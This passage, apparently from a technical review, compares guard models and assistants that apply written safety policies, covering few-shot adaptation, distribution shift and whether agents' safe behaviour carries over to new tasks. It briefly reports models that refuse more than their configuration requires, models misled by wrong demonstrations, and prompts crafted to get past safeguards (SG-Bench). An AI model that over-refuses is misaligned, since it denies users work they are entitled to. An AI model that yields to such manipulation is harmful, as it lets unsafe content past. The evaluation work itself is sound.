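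To fix this, they searched the old rules' training data for the 100 examples most similar to the five new ones, judging similarity by shared words or by a model's numerical representation of each sentence, and then ran prompt tuning on all 105. They report gains of 7 to 17 percentage points in F1 and 9 to 13 in AUC. Adding 100 random old examples hardly helped, with an average F1 of 24.2%, so the added examples had to be similar. The method also worked about as well with the least helpful choice of five new examples.

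The classifier therefore learns the new rule mostly from cases that developers had labelled under old rules. This works well for a new form of insult, which resembles insults already in the data, but would probably help less with the forum's rule about story endings, which resembles none of the old rules. Balashankar and colleagues found gains even for rules only loosely related to the others, but they caution that overlap in their data may have helped. For example, the labels for "toxic" and "obscene" had a correlation of 0.68.

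### A reasoning model that reads the policy

Later guard models relied more on the written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, write out their reasoning about the policy before they give a verdict. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding labels that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the gpt-oss models they came from and with gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model. In the main test, each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model's label was right under every policy. The paper also gives F1 scores on two older sets of harmful and harmless text.

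| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The main test is strict because a model must judge every policy correctly to get credit. A model that independently judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time would get all five right only 44% of the time. A model that scored 46.3% may therefore still have gotten most individual labels right. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or test items, so the 20b model's lead of 0.4 points over gpt-5-thinking may be luck.

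Training on policies raised the 120b model's score by 13.8 points in the main test but by only about 2.5 on each of the older datasets. Those datasets contain familiar kinds of harm, which the untrained model could already recognise, so reading policies could improve its score only slightly.

For complex risks, OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier trained on many good labels may be the better choice. Reasoning also takes a lot of time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

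### Keeping the content and changing the rule

To find out whether a guard model reads its policy, a developer can leave the content alone and change only the policy. Let P be the full list of rules, P* the rules that an item x breaks, and f the guard model. A model that follows the policy should satisfy

f(P, x) = unsafe and f(P without P*, x) = safe

In the forum example, deleting rule 1 should change the verdict on the wall-script post to "keep", but a model that labels by its general sense of harm would still remove it.

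In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test on three models using DynaBench, a set of conversations with an average of 13.8 rules each and as many as 91. One, DynaGuard-8B, is a guard model trained to apply written policies. The other two are versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general model, run with and without reasoning before it answers.

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdicts that changed to safe |
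|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

Qwen3-4B seldom labelled anything unsafe, which makes its result less impressive than it looks. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught fewer than a third of the violations when it had the full policy. The other two models had almost the same F1 as each other, so comparing them is fairer. When the relevant rule was removed, the general model in thinking mode usually changed its verdict, but the specialised guard usually did not.

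All three models did respond to whether the prompt contained any rules at all. Without rules, they called nearly everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B therefore seems to treat a list of rules as a signal to look for violations, without tying each verdict to a particular rule. On another benchmark, its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when Li and colleagues reordered the rules, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B in thinking mode hardly changed.

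Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training eroded an ability that general models retain. Their test does not include the model that DynaGuard-8B was trained from, so it can't show this loss directly. But it shows that training a model on written policies does not guarantee that it will follow a changed policy.

Their own guard, LPG, starts from Qwen3-4B and is trained on lists of rules that change with every example. Each training prompt contains 4 to 10 rules in random order, and the model has to name the rule that an unsafe item breaks. It reasons in ten internal steps instead of writing its reasoning out, which makes it about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

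The researchers tested LPG on a version of DynaBench in which they had shuffled half the rule lists and removed the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples. DynaGuard-4B, which was trained on the original benchmark, fell from 71.8% accuracy to 59.5%, while LPG fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. But the larger DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the altered version, just 0.4 points below LPG. The altered benchmark also still contains many unchanged policies, so the overall score doesn't measure how often LPG changes a verdict when it should.

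### One image under several policies

Images allow the same kind of test. A picture of a toy lightsaber is acceptable on an ordinary social network but breaks a school policy that bans even toy weapons. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,000 questions about whether a given policy allows an image. The questions use 265 images, nearly all of which are allowed under some of the benchmark's policies and blocked under others. To determine the correct answers, they had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a toy weapon, and took a majority vote. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts.

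Their Policy Shift Score compares questions about the same image and the same type of risk, such as violence. For each such group, they take every pair of questions with opposite correct answers:

score for a group = pairs with both answers right / all such pairs

The final score is the average over the groups. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, while random guessing would score about 25%. F1 is much easier to inflate. Half the questions call for blocking the image, so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of 66.7%.

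The benchmark has two parts. One uses 16 policies that also appear in the training data for Song and colleagues' own guard, PolicyShiftGuard. The other uses 12 policies that they held out of that data.

| Model | F1, training policies | Shift score, training policies | F1, held-out policies | Shift score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 | 4.2 | 54.7 | 2.2 |
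| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard, has a respectable F1 but a shift score far below random guessing, so it must have given the same answer under both policies nearly every time. It would look better than GPT-5.4 at applying the training policies if judged by F1 alone.

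PolicyShiftGuard-7B started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and improved greatly, although its F1 fell by almost 20 points on the held-out policies, where Gemini did better. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's shift score fell by only 3.4 points, which is good evidence that it learned to use the policy text. However, the held-out policies have the same layout and cover the same seven types of risk as the training policies, and Song and colleagues did not test long legal documents or policies in languages other than English.

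Much of the improvement came from training on matched pairs, in which one policy blocks an image and another permits it. Besides the usual training on correct answers, they added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − [s(block | blocking policy) − s(block | permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for answering "block", and m is the margin by which that score should be higher under the blocking policy. Without this penalty, the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. The paired stage of training, which also used 14 additional policies, raised the shift score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on the earlier training policies from 83.1 to 73.8.

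Policies that defy common sense make the test even harder, as flipped labels do in a sentiment task. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled one set of images under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image. Under the strictest, which bans pictures of a kiss, 59% of the images are unsafe. In their tests, guards trained on one fixed policy did badly on others. When Song and colleagues ran this benchmark, all six specialised guards from other developers scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no guard training. Piao and colleagues had trained one of the six to handle changing policies.

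### Assistants with adjustable safety

An assistant has a harder job than a guard model because it must write a suitable answer as well as judge what the policy allows. *Controllable Safety Alignment* puts the written safety configuration in the assistant's system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's messages. One configuration lets a game developer generate fight scenes with blood but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, excludes alcohol.

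The researchers scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and made the score negative if the answer violated the configuration. A refusal scored zero, so a model could get a high average only by helping as much as the configuration allowed.

The researchers first tried demonstrations and found them insufficient. For the models on which they systematically varied the number of examples, the benefit levelled off at around 15. GPT-4o mini scored 0.281 with no configuration, 0.251 with one, and 0.222 with a configuration and five demonstrations. Some models remained too cautious. Others ignored the rule. One, given the publisher's configuration, wrote about a man who opens a bar and serves cold beer. Good demonstrations also take a lot of work to write for every customer, and they make every prompt longer.

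The researchers suggest that the configurations are too complex for a few examples to convey. Five answers can show that violence is acceptable, but they may not show the developer's limits. The examples also have to override the default of a model that already refuses most violent requests, which is the difficulty Sorensen and colleagues found with steerability.

So they trained models to follow configurations. They sorted risky requests into eight categories of harm and wrote configurations that allowed different combinations of them. They paired each request with four configurations, some that allowed it and some that did not. They generated several answers to each request and ranked them, with a small penalty for content the configuration allowed, a larger one for failing to answer, and the largest for prohibited content. They then used supervised fine-tuning and DPO on about 122,000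 pairs of better and worse answers.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The new configurations involve weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had left out of training.

| Method | Score, training configurations | Score, new configurations | Helpful and allowed, new | Helpful but prohibited, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | 0.182 | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
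| Configuration and five demonstrations | 0.217 | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Configuration, after training | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Demonstrations helped this model a little, and training helped far more, even on new configurations. But training also raised the share of prohibited answers from 3.0% to 8.0%. In the score, a prohibited answer cancels out an equally helpful permitted one, but an owner who fears prohibited content more than refusals might prefer the untrained model. The average over four benchmarks of general ability fell only slightly, from 75.2 to 74.3.

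In a separate test with human raters and five realistic configurations, 77% of the trained model's answers were helpful and allowed, and 8% were helpful but prohibited. The model had the most trouble with requests that the configuration only partly allowed.

### Reading the policy or recognising the harm

A correct label is weak evidence that a model read the policy in its prompt if nearly every policy would give the item the same label. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) tested guard models on sets of rules that were new to its own model, and asked them both to label each item safe or unsafe and to name the category it violated. On HEx-PHI, a test set that contains only harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 labelled 95.9% of items unsafe but named the right category for only 7.2%, because it tended to answer in its own fixed format whatever categories the prompt contained. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b labelled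 96.5% unsafe and named the right category for 51.0%. The highest score for naming categories was 58.3%, from a guard trained on 167 policies.

A model has to use the list to name the category, but naming it doesn't prove that the model read the details. In the gaming forum, a model that only matched topics would connect the solo-story code with rule 1, since both concern cheating, and would miss the exception. Only a pair of prompts in which the wording of the rule changes the correct verdict can test whether the model read the details.

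The same reasoning applies to gains from demonstrations. Llama Guard's rise from 0.847 to 0.872 could mean that the examples helped it interpret OpenAI's categories, or only that they made it more or less likely to flag certain familiar topics. To tell these apart, a developer could test the model on matched pairs of prompts, with and without the demonstrations, and count how often it gets both verdicts in a pair right. If the examples raise overall accuracy but not this count, they have not helped the model apply the policy. The policies should be new to the model, and the examples should differ enough from the test items that the model cannot copy their labels.

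The examples must also match the current policy. Suppose the forum's owner deletes rule 1 but leaves the wall-script post in the prompt with the verdict "remove, rule 1". The policy now allows such posts, but the example still shows one being removed. Developers should test this conflict, because if the model follows the old example, the owner cannot change the rule just by editing it.

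## Adapting to a new task versus holding up under distribution shift

If the owner of a gaming forum edits a rule, the right verdict on a post may change, and the guard model has to adapt. The right verdict doesn't change when a member rewrites the same post in slang, so the model has to reach it despite the new wording. A few-shot test measures how well the model adapts to a new rule, but not how well it copes with slang.

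The difference is easiest to see in the expected error, which is the average loss over everything a model might meet. For few-shot adaptation, the usual definition, as in *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), starts by drawing a task, then draws the examples and the test input from that task:

adaptation error = E_τ E_{D, (x, y) ~ P_τ} [ ℓ( f(D, x), y ) ]

τ is the new task, P_τ is the distribution of its inputs and correct answers, and D is the set of k demonstrations. The model's answer to input x with D in the prompt is f(D, x), and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. With this loss, the few-shot gain is the error rate with no demonstrations minus the error rate with k.

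Under distribution shift, the task stays the same and the inputs change:

shift error = E_{(x, y) ~ Q} [ ℓ( f(x), y ) ], where Q(x) ≠ P(x) but Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

P is the distribution that the developer trained or tuned the model on, and Q is the one it is used on later. Each input has the same right answer under both, but inputs that were rare under P may be common under Q. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The formula omits D because usually nobody shows the model how to handle the change. In a safety test, ℓ would be 1 for a harmful reply, and the main result is how much the error rises from P to Q.

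A model adapts to a new task when it learns the housing office's private rule from a few sorted messages. Under distribution shift, the rule stays the same but the messages look different. For example, tenants might start dictating them, so the text arrives without punctuation and with half the words misheard, but a stopped lift would still need attention today.

### When the answer should change

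To adapt to a new task, a model must answer the same input differently when the examples show a different rule, but robustness often requires it to give the same answer when the input changes. For example, if x′ is a reworded version of x, then f(x′) should equal f(x). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as both a tool against distribution shift and a risk under it, because examples can point a model to the right rule or to a misleading cue.

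A model that follows every example will also follow bad ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 demonstrations in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. GPT-J's average accuracy across 14 classification datasets was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that matched the pattern in the examples about twice as often as it did without them, so it was copying the error and not just making more mistakes.

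Whether this behaviour counts as a failure depends on who wrote the examples and why. Researchers treated it as a sign of learning in the flipped-label tests described earlier. The housing office would want it if its unusual labels were deliberate, but not if a careless clerk had mislabelled the messages, and the prompt would be the same in both cases.

Following correct examples and following false ones are at least partly separable inside the network. Halawi and colleagues found five attention heads in GPT-J that copied false labels from earlier examples. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by 38.9% on average, with a negligible effect on accuracy when the labels were correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) that bad examples affect some frontier models' answers to unrelated questions, but not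 those of several others.

### Robustness and flexibility as grades of generalisation

A well-known definition of "robustness" and "flexibility" does not follow this distinction. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the original ARC puzzles, ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they have encountered.

| Grade | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
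|---|---|---|
| Local generalisation, or "robustness" | New cases from a known distribution, in one task or a well-defined set of tasks | Telling cats from dogs in new pictures after training on many |
| Broad generalisation, or "flexibility" | A broad category of tasks and environments, including situations its creators could not foresee | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Extreme generalisation | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Humans |

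Robustness in Chollet's sense is narrower than holding up under distribution shift, because it covers only variation that the developer anticipated. A model that stays safe when users make the spelling mistakes its developers planned for is robust. If it also stays safe under a kind of request that nobody foresaw, he would count that towards flexibility. Two developers could therefore describe the same result differently, as robustness or flexibility, depending on what each had anticipated.

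A few-shot gain is not quite what he means by flexibility either, because he requires a system to cope "without further human intervention", and a person has to write the demonstrations. He also argues that a fixed collection of benchmarks does not directly assess flexibility, however many tasks it contains, because developers know the tasks beforehand and can prepare for them. That objection applies to the six public benchmarks that Bach and colleagues used for their repaired model, but much less to ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle has a new rule.

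His grades are cumulative, so a system that reaches flexibility should already be robust. A few-shot gain does not support the same inference, because a model that adapts to new tasks may still be unreliable on old ones.

### An invented comparison

Suppose two developers apply different safety methods to the same chat model. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
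|---|---|---|
| Science questions, no examples | 58% | 70% |
| Science questions, five examples | 72% | 73% |
| Few-shot gain | +14 points | +3 points |
| Safe replies to harmful requests worded as in training | 98% | 97% |
| Safe replies to the same requests, reworded | 61% | 95% |
| Change after rewording | −37 points | −2 points |

A buyer who looked only at the few-shot gain would choose method A and get a model that fails on more than a third of reworded harmful requests. But the table doesn't show that large gains make a model fragile. Method A's developer might add reworded requests to the safety training and raise the rate of safe replies to them from 61% to 94% without changing the science scores, so the gain would still be 14 points. Method B's developer might train on refusals to one fixed phrasing and see that rate fall to 60%, while the gain stayed at 3 points.

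A model can have any combination of high or low few-shot gain and safety scores, because the few-shot tests include no harmful requests and the safety tests include no demonstrations. The two properties could still tend to occur together, for instance if both depended on the quality of pretraining, but only experiments can show whether they do. Most direct comparisons so far concern ordinary tasks such as answering questions.

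### Separating robustness from accuracy

Differences in starting score complicate comparisons of models under distribution shift, just as they complicate comparisons of few-shot gains. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted test but loses 14 points instead of 5.

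They tested 204 image classifiers and found that standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well on several natural shifts, such as a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. Their measure, effective robustness, is how far a model exceeds that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate β by fitting a straight line to the ordinary models' scores, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If β(80%) were 68%, the first model in their example would have an effective robustness of 7 points.

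A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of neighbouring video frames, but their accuracy on the shifted frames averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of model without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes accuracy on the shifted data. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

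The linear relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on shifted data is an empirical regularity that can fail. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists exceptions, including adversarial shifts, where ordinary training gives little or no protection however accurate the model is. Attempts to trick a model into unsafe replies are also adversarial, so a developer should not expect accuracy on ordinary questions to predict how well the model resists them.

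### Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, measured the effective robustness of language models. They adapted more than 350 models to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested them on 15 other question-answering datasets drawn from sources such as Amazon reviews, news reports, film plots and medical articles. Some models were fine-tuned on SQuAD, others saw SQuAD examples only in the prompt, and others got no examples.

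Models that used in-context learning did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. As the number of fine-tuning examples for the GPT-style models rose from 16 to 1,024, their SQuAD scores improved but their effective robustness fell. Neither LoRA nor two methods designed to improve robustness made a noticeable difference.

This may not show that adapting through examples is linked to holding up under shift, because the zero-shot models were also more robust than the fully fine-tuned ones, and they had no examples to adapt to. Models fine-tuned on a small number of SQuAD examples laid out as prompts had some extra robustness too. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can over-specialise a model to one task, which could explain the pattern without any link to how well a model uses examples. The advantage was also relative, since the best fully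 fine-tuned model did about as well on the other datasets as the best in-context model and beat it by more than 10 points on SQuAD. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, most of the zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness.

The measure favours models that never trained on SQuAD. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that it relies on a single in-distribution test set. SQuAD matches the training data of a model fine-tuned on it, but is like any other dataset for a zero-shot model, so the zero-shot model's scores should differ less between SQuAD and the other datasets.

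Model size was also a problem, since the in-context group included models of up to 175 billion parameters and the fine-tuned models were much smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed this difference by using the same OPT base models for both methods, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They also gave both methods the same number of examples, usually 16. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the test under distribution shift, they used HANS, whose sentence pairs share many words in ways that mislead a model relying on word overlap.

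The table gives the average accuracy on HANS with fine-tuning minus that with in-context learning, for models of equal size. The examples came from two datasets, RTE and MNLI.

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 points | +1 point |
| 6.7 billion | +12 points | +9 points |
| 13 billion | +11 points | +8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

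In-context learning in the 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on RTE than fine-tuning in the 125-million-parameter model. Comparing models of different sizes could therefore reverse the result found with models of the same size.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalises as well as in-context learning or better, and that it does better at 30 billion parameters. The table doesn't support the claim about the largest model. It comes from runs in which they chose when to stop training by ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning looked stronger when they chose the stopping point by accuracy on HANS itself, which uses information about the shift that a developer may not have. However, they show that only 50 examples from the shifted test were enough to identify the training checkpoints that generalised well.

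Later work has not settled whether fine-tuning or in-context learning generalises better. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 base models artificial languages that could not have appeared in their pretraining data, then tested whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language the models had been taught. When the researchers changed the grammar, both methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only with the smallest change. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that in-context learning could generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning from the same data, though with exceptions.

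So the choice between prompting and fine-tuning does not determine how robust a model will be. These studies also compare ways of adapting a model, and none of them shows, for a safety method, whether models with larger few-shot gains are more robust.

### When the examples are shifted too

When a developer can supply examples of the new conditions, a model that works out the rule from its prompt should adjust to them. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, tested this on a problem simple enough to have a known best answer. They trained small networks from scratch on prompts of number pairs. Each prompt followed its own linear rule, and the network had to infer the rule and predict the next value.

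During training, the inputs were lists of ten numbers centred on zero. At test time, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz moved the centre of every number by two standard deviations for a mild shift, or four for a severe one, in both the examples and the test input. The rules stayed linear, so the examples still contained the information needed to work them out. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, got moderately worse under the mild shift. Under the severe shift they could no longer learn from their examples, and neither could a simpler type of network. The networks' ranking on ordinary prompts did not predict their ranking on shifted ones. This is the most direct evidence that a network can have a good few-shot score without being robust, even when both concern the same skill.

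The failure can be abrupt. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) kept the inputs fixed and made the rules steeper. The table shows the average squared error on straight-line rules, alongside the error of a standard statistical method given the same examples.

| Range of the rule's coefficients | Transformer | Polynomial kernel regression |
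|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, as in training | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.0002 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.0007 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.002 |

Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 in the last row, so the transformer had recovered less than half of what it could have learned from the examples. Part of the cause is a final step that rescales the network's internal state, which limits how large its answers can be. Naim and colleagues trained another network without that step, and its error still rose sharply.

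These small networks were trained on only one kind of problem. A commercial chat model is trained on far more varied text, so the results don't show where such a model would fail. But they do show that a network can be near-perfect at few-shot learning under familiar conditions and still collapse under a moderate change.

Demonstrations can also make up for some kinds of distribution shift. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, distinguish an unfamiliar instruction from an unfamiliar task. They prove, under certain assumptions, that enough demonstrations can outweigh a strangely worded instruction, because each demonstration adds evidence while the effect of the instruction stays fixed.

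Whether an example helps depends on the inputs that follow it. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the value of one example i as

value of i = R_Q(D without i) − R_Q(D)

where R_Q(D) is the expected error on inputs from Q with the examples D in the prompt. A correct example can have a negative value. They gave chat models 32 labelled film reviews and rewrote some of them with a negation, such as "I can't say" in place of "I can say", updating each label to match. Every example was still right, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score with no examples at all. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models took the reversal for part of the rule. The effect was stronger in smaller models and on harder tasks.

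### Training a model to use some prompts and not others

How a developer trains a model can determine which of these prompts it handles well. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning with a few worked examples before the question in each training prompt, so that the model practises using them. They varied how closely the examples resembled the question, and tested four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation from English into four languages, with two test sets for each.

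Models trained with randomly chosen examples learned to ignore them. Their accuracy was almost the same whether the prompt contained an unrelated sentence or a close paraphrase of the one they had to translate. With close matches in the prompt, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Models trained only with similar examples used a close match well, but were less accurate when the prompt contained nothing similar.

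Malu and colleagues traced the second problem partly to copying. They shuffled the translations so that each example sentence had the wrong one beside it, then checked whether the model reproduced any translation in the prompt other than the one now beside the closest match. Models trained on similar examples did this more often. Training worked best with a mixture of prompts, some with random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among several random ones. This mixture gave good accuracy at every level of similarity, and results on database queries were broadly the same. The prompts never contained more than five examples, and all the tasks had short inputs, so the findings may not hold for long conversations.

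The same model could show a large or small few-shot gain depending on which examples the tester picked. A developer checking a safety method should run the few-shot test once with random examples and once with examples that closely match the test question, and include some prompts where the closest match has the wrong answer. If safety training has taught the model to ignore its examples, the gain will be small even with close matches. If it has taught the model to copy them, the gain may look good until the examples are wrong.

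## Whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks and settings

Suppose the housing office lets its model book repairs as well as sort messages. The model is now an agent, a system that acts through tools such as a calendar or an email account. A few example bookings may be enough to teach it the new task. But it must also follow the office's rules for every job, such as never giving a tenant's phone number to a stranger, even if the examples don't show how those rules apply to bookings.

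In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier studies in which agents could do new tasks but did not do them safely. They ask whether better training could fix this, or whether safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over.

### Copying a safe teacher

The researchers study imitation learning, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's actions. One student copies an unsafe teacher, which does each task without regard to safety but doesn't try to cause harm. Another copies a safe teacher, which does the same tasks under safety requirements. Both students are then tested on new tasks. The researchers measure imitation error, the distance between a student's action and the one its own teacher would take in the same situation. They don't compare rewards, because safety requirements can lower the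 reward that even a perfect agent could earn.

Safety has two parts in this work. Risk avoidance means staying out of situations the agent knows are dangerous, as when a delivery drone avoids restricted airspace. Risk handling means coping with problems that arise, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message.

### Why the safe action can change faster

Suppose a drone has to reach a point behind a tower, and the destination moves one metre to the right. A drone that ignores the tower changes its heading slightly. If the drone must stay clear of the tower, its best route may switch from the left side to the right. A student that has practised on nearby destinations can estimate the small change of heading, but it may well miss the switch.

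Slutzky and colleagues prove a related result for linear control, a simple standard model of steering a system:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

Here x is the system's state, such as its position and speed, u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The matrix A determines how much of the present state carries over to the next step, while B and D determine how strongly actions and disturbances affect the next state. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of departure from the target, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for acting. Each task has a best rule, K(Q), for turning the current state into an action. K_unsafe is the best rule when disturbances are random and average to zero, and K_safe is the best rule against the worst disturbances within a fixed limit.

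The Lipschitz constant measures how fast a rule can change, as the largest change in the rule per unit of change in the task:

Lip(K) = largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Under certain conditions, the researchers prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [ ‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖² · ‖R⁻¹‖) ] · Lip(K_unsafe)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how A, B and R are aligned. If ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α all equal 1, the multiplier is 1 / (6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ at 0.01, the safe rule's fastest change is at least 16 times that of the unsafe rule. With ‖A‖ at 0.2, the multiplier is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule changes faster.

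When ‖A‖ is small, the system nearly settles by itself, so the guarantee is strongest for systems that need control least. In simulations of randomly drawn systems, however, the safe rule consistently had the larger estimated constant, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold. The constant measures only the steepest change, which might affect just a narrow range of tasks. The researchers also rely on other work to link the constant to the difficulty of learning.

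The argument applies better to an agent that has to do a job carefully than to a chat model that only has to decline dangerous requests. If the safe reply to every dangerous request is the same refusal, the right action hardly changes from one to the next.

### Three experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues tested the idea on the linear problem, a simulated quadcopter and an office agent. In the quadcopter test, the student was a small neural network that learned to fly to 30 target positions and then had to reach 10 new ones. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against pushes of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight.

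The office agent used customer relationship management software, in which staff keep records of clients and sales. The student was Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They created and updated records through a web browser, for example by adding an account with a specified name, phone number and state. The safe teacher's prompt contained seven rules, including that it had to warn the user before saving personal data, before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits, and before setting a due date earlier than the start date. The researchers gave each field that could hold an invalid value a 40% chance of having one, so that the rules often applied. The students trained on 24 kinds of task and were tested on 6 new ones. The researchers ran the experiment with eight random seeds.

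| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018.1 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, handles pushes | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Customer management | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

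The settings use different scales, so results can be compared only within a setting. In customer management, both students copied their teachers about equally well on familiar kinds of task. On new kinds, errors rose by 1.2 points for the unsafe teacher's student and by 9.5 points for the safe teacher's student. The standard deviation between runs was only 2 to 4 points. The quadcopter differences are smaller than they look. On new targets, the safe teachers' students typically missed the right action by 12 to 14% of its size, compared with 5% for the unsafe teacher's student.

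None of these figures is a rate of unsafe behaviour. In customer management, an action counts as correct only if it matches the teacher's text exactly, so a student that gives a required warning in other words gets no credit. The safe teacher has to write extra warnings, so differences in wording may account for part of the gap. The student also had to work out the seven rules from recordings of the teacher, whereas a company could put the rules in the agent's prompt.

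The researchers used only imitation learning, and safe behaviour may carry over better with other kinds of training. They suspect that more training on a limited set of tasks won't be enough, and suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them.

### The same question in another format

Changes much smaller than a new task can affect safety, as the four added tokens did in Bach and colleagues' adversarial test. Early work on chat models found large differences between question formats. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) collected 1,442 harmful requests. In some tests the model received the request itself, with or without text meant to get past its safeguards. In others it had to choose the better of a harmless and a harmful reply, or label a single reply safe or unsafe. The table shows how often four of the 13 models tested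 failed.

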